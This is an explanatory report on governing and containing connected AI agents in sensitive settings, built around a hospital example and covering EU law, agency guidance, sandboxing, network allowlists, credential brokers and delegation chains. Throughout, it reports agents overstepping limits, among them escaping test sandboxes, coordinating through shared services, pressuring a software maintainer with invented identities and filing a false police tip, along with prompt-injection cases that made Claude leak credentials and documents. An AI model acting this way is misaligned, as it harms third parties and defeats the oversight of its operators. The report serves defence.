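The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law in this area that regulates AI systems specifically. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). The second is AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as pricing health insurance and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare (Annex III). The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence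 or national security purposes.

The agents in the hospital's chain could fall into different categories. An agent that decides for a public authority whether a patient qualifies for treatment would probably be high-risk. The status of a private insurer's agent that decides whether a policy covers an operation is less clear, because Annex III mentions risk assessment and pricing but not claims. The records agent may not be high-risk if it only summarises. The Act could then require detailed logs for the agent that makes the decision but none for the records agent, where the mistake began.

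Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a fixed list of things to record, including the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the provider must work out which events to log. Organisations must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Michael Cooper argues that records reconstructed afterwards would not comply, so engineers have to build in logging from the start, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*.

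*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors fall short of this duty when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or superficial review, which such logs do not show. In the hospital, an ordinary log might show that a clinician clicked "approve" on the referral but not whether the clinician could see the attached psychiatric history. The argument is plausible, but no court or regulator has settled how much detail Article 12 demands.

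The cybersecurity duty in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. This seems to cover an instruction planted in a clinic's letter. The article also calls for resilience to errors from a system's interaction with people or other systems. This provision is the closest the Act comes to addressing connected AI, but it concerns each high-risk system's own resilience and does not require anyone to test the hospital's and insurer's agents together.

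Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

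Even after those dates, a system put on the market before its deadline falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and it adds no special duties for agents.

| Binding rules | Whom they bind | Access to data | Connections | Logging |
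|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Orders 13526 and 13556 | Federal agencies, and contractors through their contracts | Clearance and need to know for classified information; a lawful government purpose for CUI | No such information in AI connected to unapproved environments | Set by separate federal standards |
| HIPAA | Hospitals, health insurers and companies that process data for them | Minimum necessary, with an exception for treatment | Contracts with companies that process patient data | Activity in systems that contain patient data |
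| New York's Part 500 | Banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state | What each user's job requires | Security standards for outside suppliers | Transactions for five years, security audit trails for three |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of high-risk systems in the EU | Mostly left to data protection law | Resilience to outside attacks and to errors from other systems | Automatic logs, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

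None of these rules has specific requirements for AI systems from several organisations acting together. A company that sells several agents as one product might have to treat them as a single system under the AI Act, but the hospital's and insurer's agents are separate products controlled by different organisations.

### What security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, none of whom are required to follow it. It divides the risks into five categories, all of which appear in the hospital example.

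| Risk category | What the agencies warn about | How it could arise at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with too much access, or attackers using an agent's identity | The referral agent can open every patient's notes because that is convenient |
| Design and configuration | Permissions checked only once, and poor separation between agents | The records agent keeps answering a clinician who has left the hospital |
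| Behaviour | Shortcuts, misunderstood goals, deception and manipulation | The referral agent marks routine cases urgent to get faster approval |
| Structural | Errors and attacks that spread between agents and tools | The insurer's agent approves surgery on the wrong knee because an earlier summary was wrong |
| Accountability | Chains of decisions that no one can trace | Neither organisation can tell which agent added the psychiatric history |

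The agencies recommend giving agents different jobs and strictly controlling what passes between them. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and agents should verify each other whenever they communicate. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions. If it delegates authority, the delegation should be approved, expire at a set time and leave a record of who granted what to whom. The agencies also recommend keeping a single log of all exchanges between agents. Agents should not be able to write to this log, and a human should give approval before anyone deletes records.

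Some of this advice is stronger than the rest. A log that agents cannot alter limits what a compromised agent can hide, whichever model it uses. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human for high stakes. Using several agents helps less when they make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models often do. The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and do not measure how well any recommended control works. They acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

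For that reason, they advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They recommend starting with such tasks, extending an agent's access gradually, and checking whether simpler automation would do the job. If the hospital followed this advice strictly, it could let agents reorder bandages but not summarise psychiatric notes or commit an insurer's money. Yet in the same document, the agencies explain how to separate high-risk agents and when a human should approve high-impact actions. They apparently expect some organisations to use agents in sensitive settings anyway, and they acknowledge in their opening paragraph that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

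The Australian Signals Directorate recommends as further reading two earlier sets of official guidance, which cover particular restricted domains and kinds of data. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published advice on AI data security. They ask organisations to record where their data came from, use digital signatures and similar checks to detect tampering, and encrypt sensitive data. They also recommend giving an AI system's output the same sensitivity label as its input in most cases. At the hospital, a summary drawn from psychiatric notes would remain as restricted as the notes. This default is cautious, but it could make a harmless appointment request as hard to share as the file an agent used to write it.

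The other guidance, from December 2025, concerns AI in industrial control, where computers operate physical equipment such as valves, turbines and pumps. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no persistent connection back into the plant. For example, an AI system that predicts pump failures could receive copies of the sensor readings but could not change the pump's speed. A worker would read the prediction and decide what to do. This is slower than automatic control, but the limit on the AI system does not depend on how the model behaves.

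Both documents are voluntary and mostly concern one AI system and its data or equipment. They contain little about what happens when several agents combine data or depend on one another's decisions.

### How far NIST has got

Most federal computer systems must comply with NIST's *Special Publication 800-53*, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that is also widely copied elsewhere. It includes controls for least privilege, logging and the flow of information between systems. An *overlay* selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology. An overlay for connected agents could, for example, specify what the general control on information flow requires when one agent sends another a free-text summary.

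No such overlay exists yet. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 for a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project will cover five uses:

- AI assistants based on language models
- predictive AI
- single agents
- several agents working together
- AI development

The only overlay document available to download in early December 2026 was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST had released for discussion in January. An outline comes before a first public draft, and the multi-agent overlay had no published outline, so it was at least two steps from a draft that organisations could comment on. The predictive AI outline is not much help with the referral agent, because it covers programs such as those that estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital.

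On 20 October 2026 NIST changed the project's name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS. An executive order of 29 September had instructed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new name does not mean that the overlays now cover more powerful systems.

NIST's other work on agents is also at an early stage. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that NIST launched in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. NIST asked for comments on agent security and on a separate paper about agent identity, and promised guidelines later. The initiative itself imposes no requirements. In November NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on agents and countermeasures, meant to give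 later standards a common vocabulary, with comments due by 18 December. On 9 December NIST (2026) released for comment a draft successor to its general framework for managing AI risk.

The most specific recent document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say it may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. They recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents cannot coordinate without permission. They also recommend routing network access through a monitored gateway and, where possible, allowing access only to destinations on an approved list. They tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses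 in the controls around them.

The practices focus on what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The hospital would have a control incident if its referral agent got around a permission check to finish a booking faster. If the agent obeyed a command that an attacker had hidden in a clinic's letter, a technique called prompt injection, that would be a cybersecurity incident instead, because the attacker instructed the action. In a chain of agents, staff may not know which kind of incident they have until they trace the messages, so they need the same logs for both.

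Advice on what to do after an incident also has gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. It identifies future work that includes updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The hospital and insurer would face the question of responsibility as soon as both organisations' agents had contributed to a wrong decision.

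### Should agents work in sensitive settings yet?

While security agencies were advising caution, the US Defense Department was expanding its use of commercial AI. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported in May 2026 that the department had made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The companies will make their AI available on networks that hold information classified up to secret and on others that hold highly restricted data. The NSA, one of the six agencies that advised using agents only for non-sensitive tasks, is part of the department.

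The department expects AI to bring scattered information together faster and help troops understand complicated situations and make decisions. It also wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on one. The wider administration favours speed for economic and strategic reasons. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump argued that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation and that advanced AI strengthens the country, while acknowledging that it raises new security concerns. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a presidential memo that month also called for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies. In September, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported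 that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

Organisations also have practical reasons to adopt agents. NIST points out that agents' usefulness depends on their ability to work with internal data and outside systems. An agent barred from sensitive data can do little in a hospital or an intelligence agency, where people work mostly with sensitive data. An organisation that waits may also learn less about how agents fail in its own setting.

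The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say, in effect, that nobody can yet show that these systems are safe enough. Standards are immature, tests may not match real conditions, and agents can behave differently during tests. Rules for human staff do not always work for agents, which act faster than people can monitor and can hand tasks to other agents without people seeing it. Until this improves, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency.

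The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Defense Department announced where commercial AI would run, but it was unclear in May how the department would use it. A model that answers an analyst's questions on a secret network poses different risks from an agent that can send orders or alter records there. The agreements also do not necessarily break ISOO's rule, which allows AI to handle classified information in a suitably approved environment. The disagreement is over how much authority to give agents before good tests exist, and the agencies have the stronger case when actions are hard to undo. Their advice is less convincing for tasks such as searching documents that the user is already allowed to read, where ordinary software can block every other action.

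The agreements allow the department to put the companies' AI to "lawful operational use". An earlier dispute over that standard led the department to exclude Anthropic. If the law sets the limit, gaps in the law matter more, and neither the executive orders nor ISOO's notice has specific rules for agents that pass information to one another within an approved network. Although keeping such a network off the internet makes it harder for secrets to leak, it does not stop an agent from giving one analyst's file to a colleague who has the right clearance but no need to know.

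## How is an AI system sealed off, and how well does the seal hold?

Organisations usually seal off an agent by running its code in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the code can reach. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes using sandboxes for games from unknown developers and for software that may be malicious. An agent calls for similar caution because it writes new programs as it works, and most of them run without anyone reviewing them first.

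A sandbox typically confines this code but not the model. The model often runs on a vendor's servers, where it receives text and sends back commands for the harness to carry out inside the sandbox. If the hospital's records agent uses a model hosted this way, every note it summarises leaves the hospital, however strong the sandbox is. The hospital must either trust the vendor with the notes, under the contract that HIPAA requires, or run the model on its own computers.

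### Six ways to separate programs

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with other software on the same machine. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. Programs must go through the kernel to open files, so a flaw in the kernel can expose every program that uses it.

The lightest kind of sandbox uses operating-system permissions, which the kernel enforces by blocking some of a program's actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Code in this sandbox can read the user's files but can write only in the project folder, and it has no network access by default. The tool previously prompted users to approve each risky step. They approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. The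 sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Its settings suit a programmer worried about damaged files, but a hospital would also have to restrict reading, since an agent that can open every file on a machine can leak any of them.

A container gives a program its own view of files, network connections and other running programs, as if it had a computer to itself, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. OpenAI ran its research agents' code in containers until July 2026, when agents broke out of a test environment and the company began requiring small virtual machines.

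A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program with few privileges. It handles most of the sandboxed program's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the real kernel, which makes flaws in the real kernel harder to reach. Anthropic uses one, gVisor, when Claude runs code for users of its website.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among several of them. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the simulated devices, so they start faster and have fewer parts to attack. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed a tester's conclusion, based on trials with GPT 5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled at hacking. Even a simulated display added something to attack. This supports removing unneeded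 devices, but it doesn't show that a stripped-down machine would contain such an agent.

Separate hardware gives an agent its own computer, so it shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with other agents. The computers usually still share a network and the accounts that staff use to manage them.

The strictest arrangement, often called an air gap, is a network with no outside connection. People carry data in and out by hand, or a link sends it in one direction only. The model has to run inside the network, so the organisation must buy computers powerful enough to run it. The hospital could keep a records agent on such a network, but not a referral agent that has to contact the insurer.

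| Method | What neighbours share | What a single flaw could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system permissions | Kernel, and often files and a user account | Whatever the user can reach, or the whole machine if the flaw is in the kernel | Little loss of speed, but the rules are easy to get wrong |
| Container | Kernel | Every container on the machine | Little loss of speed, some work to set up |
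| User-space kernel | The real kernel, reached through the substitute | The substitute kernel; reaching the rest of the machine usually takes a second flaw | Slower file and network use, and some programs fail |
| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor and processor | Every virtual machine on the computer, if the flaw is in the hypervisor | Extra memory and start-up time |
| Separate hardware | Network and management accounts | Every computer that a stolen management account controls | More computers to buy and maintain |
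| No outside connection | The internal network, and the media that bring in data | The whole internal network, if an update is infected | Updates by hand and no outside services |

Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder to use and monitor. Anthropic put its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in a full virtual machine because most of its users are not programmers and cannot judge whether a command is safe. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up left the user without a working agent. Anthropic then moved the loop that runs the model outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring.

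### Rules for outbound traffic

Even a strong virtual machine offers little protection for data if the code inside can send it anywhere. A safer network rule blocks all outbound connections except those to destinations on an approved list, or allowlist. A gateway outside the sandbox should enforce the list, so that code inside cannot change it.

Data can leak even through an approved destination. Claude Cowork cannot work without contacting Anthropic's service, so its network filter let that traffic through. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude send a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service, because the filter did not check which account would receive them. Anthropic changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the session's own access token. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function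 available at that destination.

In the hospital, a rule that allows the referral agent to contact the insurer's website would also let it use any general upload page on that site. A narrower rule would permit only the payment request form, submitted from the hospital's account. The gateway could then check the form's fields as well as where the form is being sent.

The hospital can store copies of medical websites on its own network, so that agents can look things up without sending queries outside it. The copies need regular updates and may still contain planted instructions.

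### Credentials, workspaces and memory

An agent needs proof of permission to open a patient's file or book an operating theatre. The simplest approach is to put a password or access key in its sandbox, but then anything that misleads the agent can also expose the key. In February 2026 an Anthropic security tester persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the safety checks had little basis for flagging it. Blocking the outbound connection or keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't access them would have stopped the theft whatever the model did.

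Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends keeping reusable credentials away from the model. At the hospital, this could work in four steps:

1. The records agent asks a broker, a trusted program outside its sandbox, for a patient's orthopaedic notes.
2. The broker checks whether the clinician's request permits this.
3. The broker attaches a credential that expires within minutes and sends the request to the records system.
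4. The agent receives the notes but never sees the credential.

The short lifetime limits what a thief could do with a stolen credential. It does less to stop the agent itself from misusing its access, since an agent can make thousands of requests in a few minutes, so the credential must also be limited to the delegated task. Each sandbox needs its own credential, because if two agents share one, the system that receives it cannot tell them apart or shut out only one.

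A disposable workspace removes whatever an agent leaves behind. The hospital starts each task from a clean copy of the sandbox and deletes the copy when the task ends, as Anthropic does with the files that Claude creates on its website. This keeps a harmful file in one patient's referral from affecting the next. Deletion also destroys any useful work the agent has not saved elsewhere, and investigators lose evidence unless the logs have already been copied out of the sandbox.

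Agents that keep memories between tasks lose part of this protection, because planted instructions can persist in those memories. Anthropic expects checks at start-up to become more common, and Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory between agents may protect them more durably than filtering prompts. The hospital could give each agent its own memory and divide the records agent's memory by patient. A note about one patient then couldn't influence another's referral, but the agent also couldn't carry over useful information, such as a clinic's new address, unless staff maintained a separate store for it.

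### How a shared service joins two sandboxes

Suppose the hospital puts its records agent and referral agent in separate virtual machines and blocks all traffic between them. Both agents need to turn scanned letters into text, so the hospital lets them use the same conversion service. To save time, the service stores the text of each letter and returns it if anyone asks for it again. After the records agent converts a psychiatric letter, the referral agent may be able to retrieve the text from the service, even though neither agent has left its virtual machine and no message has passed directly between them.

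The hospital can search for such routes by making two lists for each agent: the places where it can write and the places from which it can read. If W(A) is the set of places where agent A can write and R(B) is the set from which agent B can read, information can pass from A to B whenever

W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅

This means that at least one place appears in both sets, in this case the conversion service's store, which is in W(records agent) and R(referral agent). The hospital must also trace data that one service copies to another, since a backup system or search index can complete a route that neither list shows. If ten agents can all read from and write to one service, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible one-way routes between pairs.

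Some remedies close the route without removing the service. The hospital can run a separate copy for each agent, which costs more, or make the service delete every letter after conversion, which slows it down. For a library of software or reference documents, staff can add the contents and give all agents read-only access, so that the agents cannot store messages there. As Lampson foresaw, a slower route may remain if one agent can measure how busy another keeps the service.

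According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this kind of link contributed to the July 2026 incident, when agents that the company meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared service for installing software. OpenAI provided the service so that the agents could get the software packages they needed without downloading them directly from the internet.

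### When an agent can reach more than it should use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents could cause trouble without getting past any barrier. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It kept the agents in virtual machines but gave them internet access to download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

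In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

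No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox held, but the agents' access let them do more than AISI had meant to authorize. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a security control. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, similarly distinguishes between a sandbox, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and the separate control needed to determine what the agent may do there. In CoSAI's example, an agent's permissions specified which gym booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

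The open internet also connected the runs to one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts.

The figure of 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. The test concerned hacking, the usual filters were off, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed legitimately, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI now requires a specific reason before giving a test internet access, and it is building more detailed network controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's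 cyber tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on outside servers, getting around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used the form to send police an invented tip about an unsolved killing while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

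Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported the cut-off. Blocking the connection makes some tests less realistic, since an agent may behave differently on a stored copy of a website, but it stops every kind of form submission, including those that the people writing the instructions did not anticipate.

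### OpenAI's requirements after July 2026

OpenAI adopted stricter isolation in August 2026. The central requirement is that a single compromised workload or supporting service must not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. (A workload is a computing job, such as one test of an agent.) The agents involved in the July incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach services that did. OpenAI's technical report sets out several measures to close such indirect routes:

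- Code from high-risk or untrusted models must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent sets of controls restrict each of these sandboxes' connections, one at the sandbox itself and one in the surrounding computer cluster.
- High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access. If a task needs web material, they may use only a service that supplies stored copies.
- Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.
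- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach.

How much two barriers help depends on whether they can fail separately. Suppose a gateway and a firewall each have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can exploit. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both barriers have one is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If both run the same software, one flaw may open both, and the chance stays close to 1%. Sharing an administrator password creates the same weakness. Two different products under separate administrators would therefore protect the hospital's records better than two copies of the same firewall.

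The requirements are OpenAI's description of its own plans, and it was still putting some of them in place when it published them. They also delayed its work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks on models meant for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Many other research workloads had to wait until they met the tougher standard. A hospital has fewer computers to rebuild, but it may not be able to suspend a service that patients rely on while it rebuilds them.

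### Testing the boundary

A sandbox may lack a barrier that everyone believes it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox before the tests began would probably have revealed the error.

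Finding the error afterwards took much more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

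Before using an agent, the hospital can list the connections that should work and those that should fail, then run a program inside the sandbox that tries them all. The program needs to try the permitted connections too, because a sandbox with a broken network would pass a test of only the forbidden ones. To look for hidden links, staff can put a harmless marked file in the records agent's sandbox and check whether any other agent can find it, including through shared services and backups. They can also have a capable agent search for weaknesses on an isolated network that holds only invented patient data.

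A test in which nothing gets through still leaves some uncertainty. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the chance per attempt is below 1%. An agent that makes thousands of attempts could still succeed, and the calculation no longer applies once someone changes the network or introduces a more capable model. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but its agents combined flaws that were unknown at the time.

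Testing therefore has to continue while the agents are working. OpenAI warns that unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, and it is developing automated tests that use its own models to attack its boundaries. It is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm if anything accesses them. For example, the hospital could create a record for a fictitious patient. No legitimate task would require opening it, so any agent that did would deserve immediate attention.

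Anthropic made unplanned use of a similar device after its February test. Staff were discussing the malicious prompt on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read messages there. Staff then added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Is sandboxing enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, tries to judge other people's arguments on this question. One can read the recent incidents as failures of ordinary security work. Green points out that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the improvised message board in late May but did nothing, and that the company left a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched for weeks. On this reading, organisations need to build and maintain their sandboxes better, and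 the measures OpenAI adopted in August are the right response.

Other facts in Green's account suggest that better maintenance will not be enough. The agents also used previously unknown flaws, which installing patches promptly would not have fixed. Anthropic and Google also had incidents. In late September, about a month after publishing its requirements, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a chatbot outside the company. This suggests that an organisation with a large security budget can struggle to close every route, but it does not prove that the full set of controls failed, because OpenAI had not finished upgrading all its research systems by late August.

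Green also describes a risk that would remain even if a sandbox had no flaws. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Green observes that separately sandboxed agents left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal agents belonging to different people could pass instructions in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. Green warns that this could make a worm possible. Such a worm would spread much as Lee and Tiwari's self-copying instructions did, though Green had not seen one outside research.

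A sandbox cannot remove this risk from the hospital's referral agent, because that agent's job is to exchange messages with clinics and insurers. It also needs limits on whom it deals with and what its messages may contain. A sandbox can provide most of the protection for the records agent if that agent only summarises files for the clinician who asked. The hospital can then run it without any outside connection, delete its workspace after each request and keep its summaries away from other agents.

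## How is it decided which AI systems may deal with each other?

The hospital cannot fully seal off its referral agent, so it must decide which other agents the referral agent may deal with, for what purpose and for how long. The insurer must make the same decisions about the hospital's agents. Organisations already make such decisions about employees and ordinary programs, and most proposals for AI agents adapt the methods they use.

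### Identity, permission and delegation

Suppose the insurer receives a message from a sender that calls itself the hospital's referral agent. The insurer needs to know whether the sender is that agent (authentication), what that agent may do (authorisation) and for whom it is acting (delegation). Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The sender may be the genuine referral agent but have no right to change a patient's policy. It may also be allowed to request payments but be requesting one that no clinician asked for.

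Permission for one step also does not extend to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. Using an outside company's translation service on a patient's notes discloses them to that company, so the referral agent needs separate authorisation to do this.

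Authentication usually relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps a private key, and an authority that both sides trust issues a certificate linking the matching public key to the hospital. The insurer sends a random number, the agent's software signs it with the private key, and the insurer uses the public key to check the signature. An impostor who copies the certificate cannot produce the signature without the private key. Like other credentials, the private key should stay outside the model's context.

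### One request, step by step

A clinician asks the referral agent to get a knee operation approved. The request could proceed as follows:

1. **Identity check.** The referral agent's software proves its identity to the hospital's authorisation server. When it later connects to the insurer, each side checks the other's certificate.
2. **Token.** The authorisation server issues an access token, a signed digital pass. The token names the clinician, the referral agent and the insurer. It permits one payment request for one patient's knee operation and expires after ten minutes.
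3. **Policy decision.** The hospital's gateway compares the request with the token and the hospital's rules. It blocks the request if the recipient is wrong or an attachment is not on the permitted list. The insurer's gateway then checks the token and applies the insurer's own rules before its agent sees the request.
4. **Record.** Both gateways store the token's identifier, the request, the rule they applied and the result.

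The hospital needs its own gateway because a refusal by the insurer would come after the data had left the hospital. Both gateways are ordinary software, so persuasive wording in a request cannot change their rules. However, they cannot reliably detect when a free-text summary hints at a psychiatric history.

The record should also distinguish what the clinician asked for from what the agent chose to do. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked NIST to support this distinction.

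Restrictions can disappear between these steps even when every component works correctly. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system turns this into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service, which sees only a valid credential, would deliver anything to anyone. If P is the set of actions that the hospital approved and E is the set that its tokens and gateways actually allow, the hospital needs

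E ⊆ P

This means that the controls must allow only actions the hospital approved. Controls that block some approved actions still meet the condition, but they prevent some useful work. A tool can stop meeting the condition even if its name and inputs stay the same, for example if an update makes it forward data to another company.

### Chains of delegation

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the referral agent needs a scan report as evidence for the insurer. It sends a request to the records agent, which sends one to a third agent that searches the hospital's archive of scans. Each agent should pass on only the authority that the next agent needs.

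| Delegation | Data | Actions | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician to referral agent | One patient's orthopaedic notes and scans | Read, and send evidence to the insurer | 18:00 |
| Referral agent to records agent | The same patient's scan reports | Read | 14:30 |
| Records agent to imaging agent | The report on the right knee | Read once | 14:10 |

The sets of actions that the three delegations permit, A₁, A₂ and A₃, must satisfy A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁. The first set, A₁, can include only actions that the clinician is permitted to take.

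The archive, which receives the final request, should be able to verify the whole chain without trusting the agents in between. It checks that the clinician authorised the first delegation and that each later delegation is signed by the agent named in the previous one. It also checks that no delegation grants more than the one before it, that none has expired and that the requester holds the key named in the last one. If the records agent had written "all scans" in its delegation, the archive would compare this with the referral agent's narrower grant and refuse the request.

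The shortcut is to let the imaging agent log in with the records agent's service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The records agent serves every clinician, so its account might open the files of all 200,000 patients, when access should have been limited to one report. If a planted instruction makes the imaging agent request a different patient's scans, the archive will supply them because the account has the right to open them. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. As with any shared credential, the archive's log will not show which clinician or agent started the request.

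Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use cryptographic tokens to prevent an agent from widening the authority it passes on. But these tokens cannot correct an initial grant that was too broad, and some systems rely on a model to choose the permissions that fit the task.

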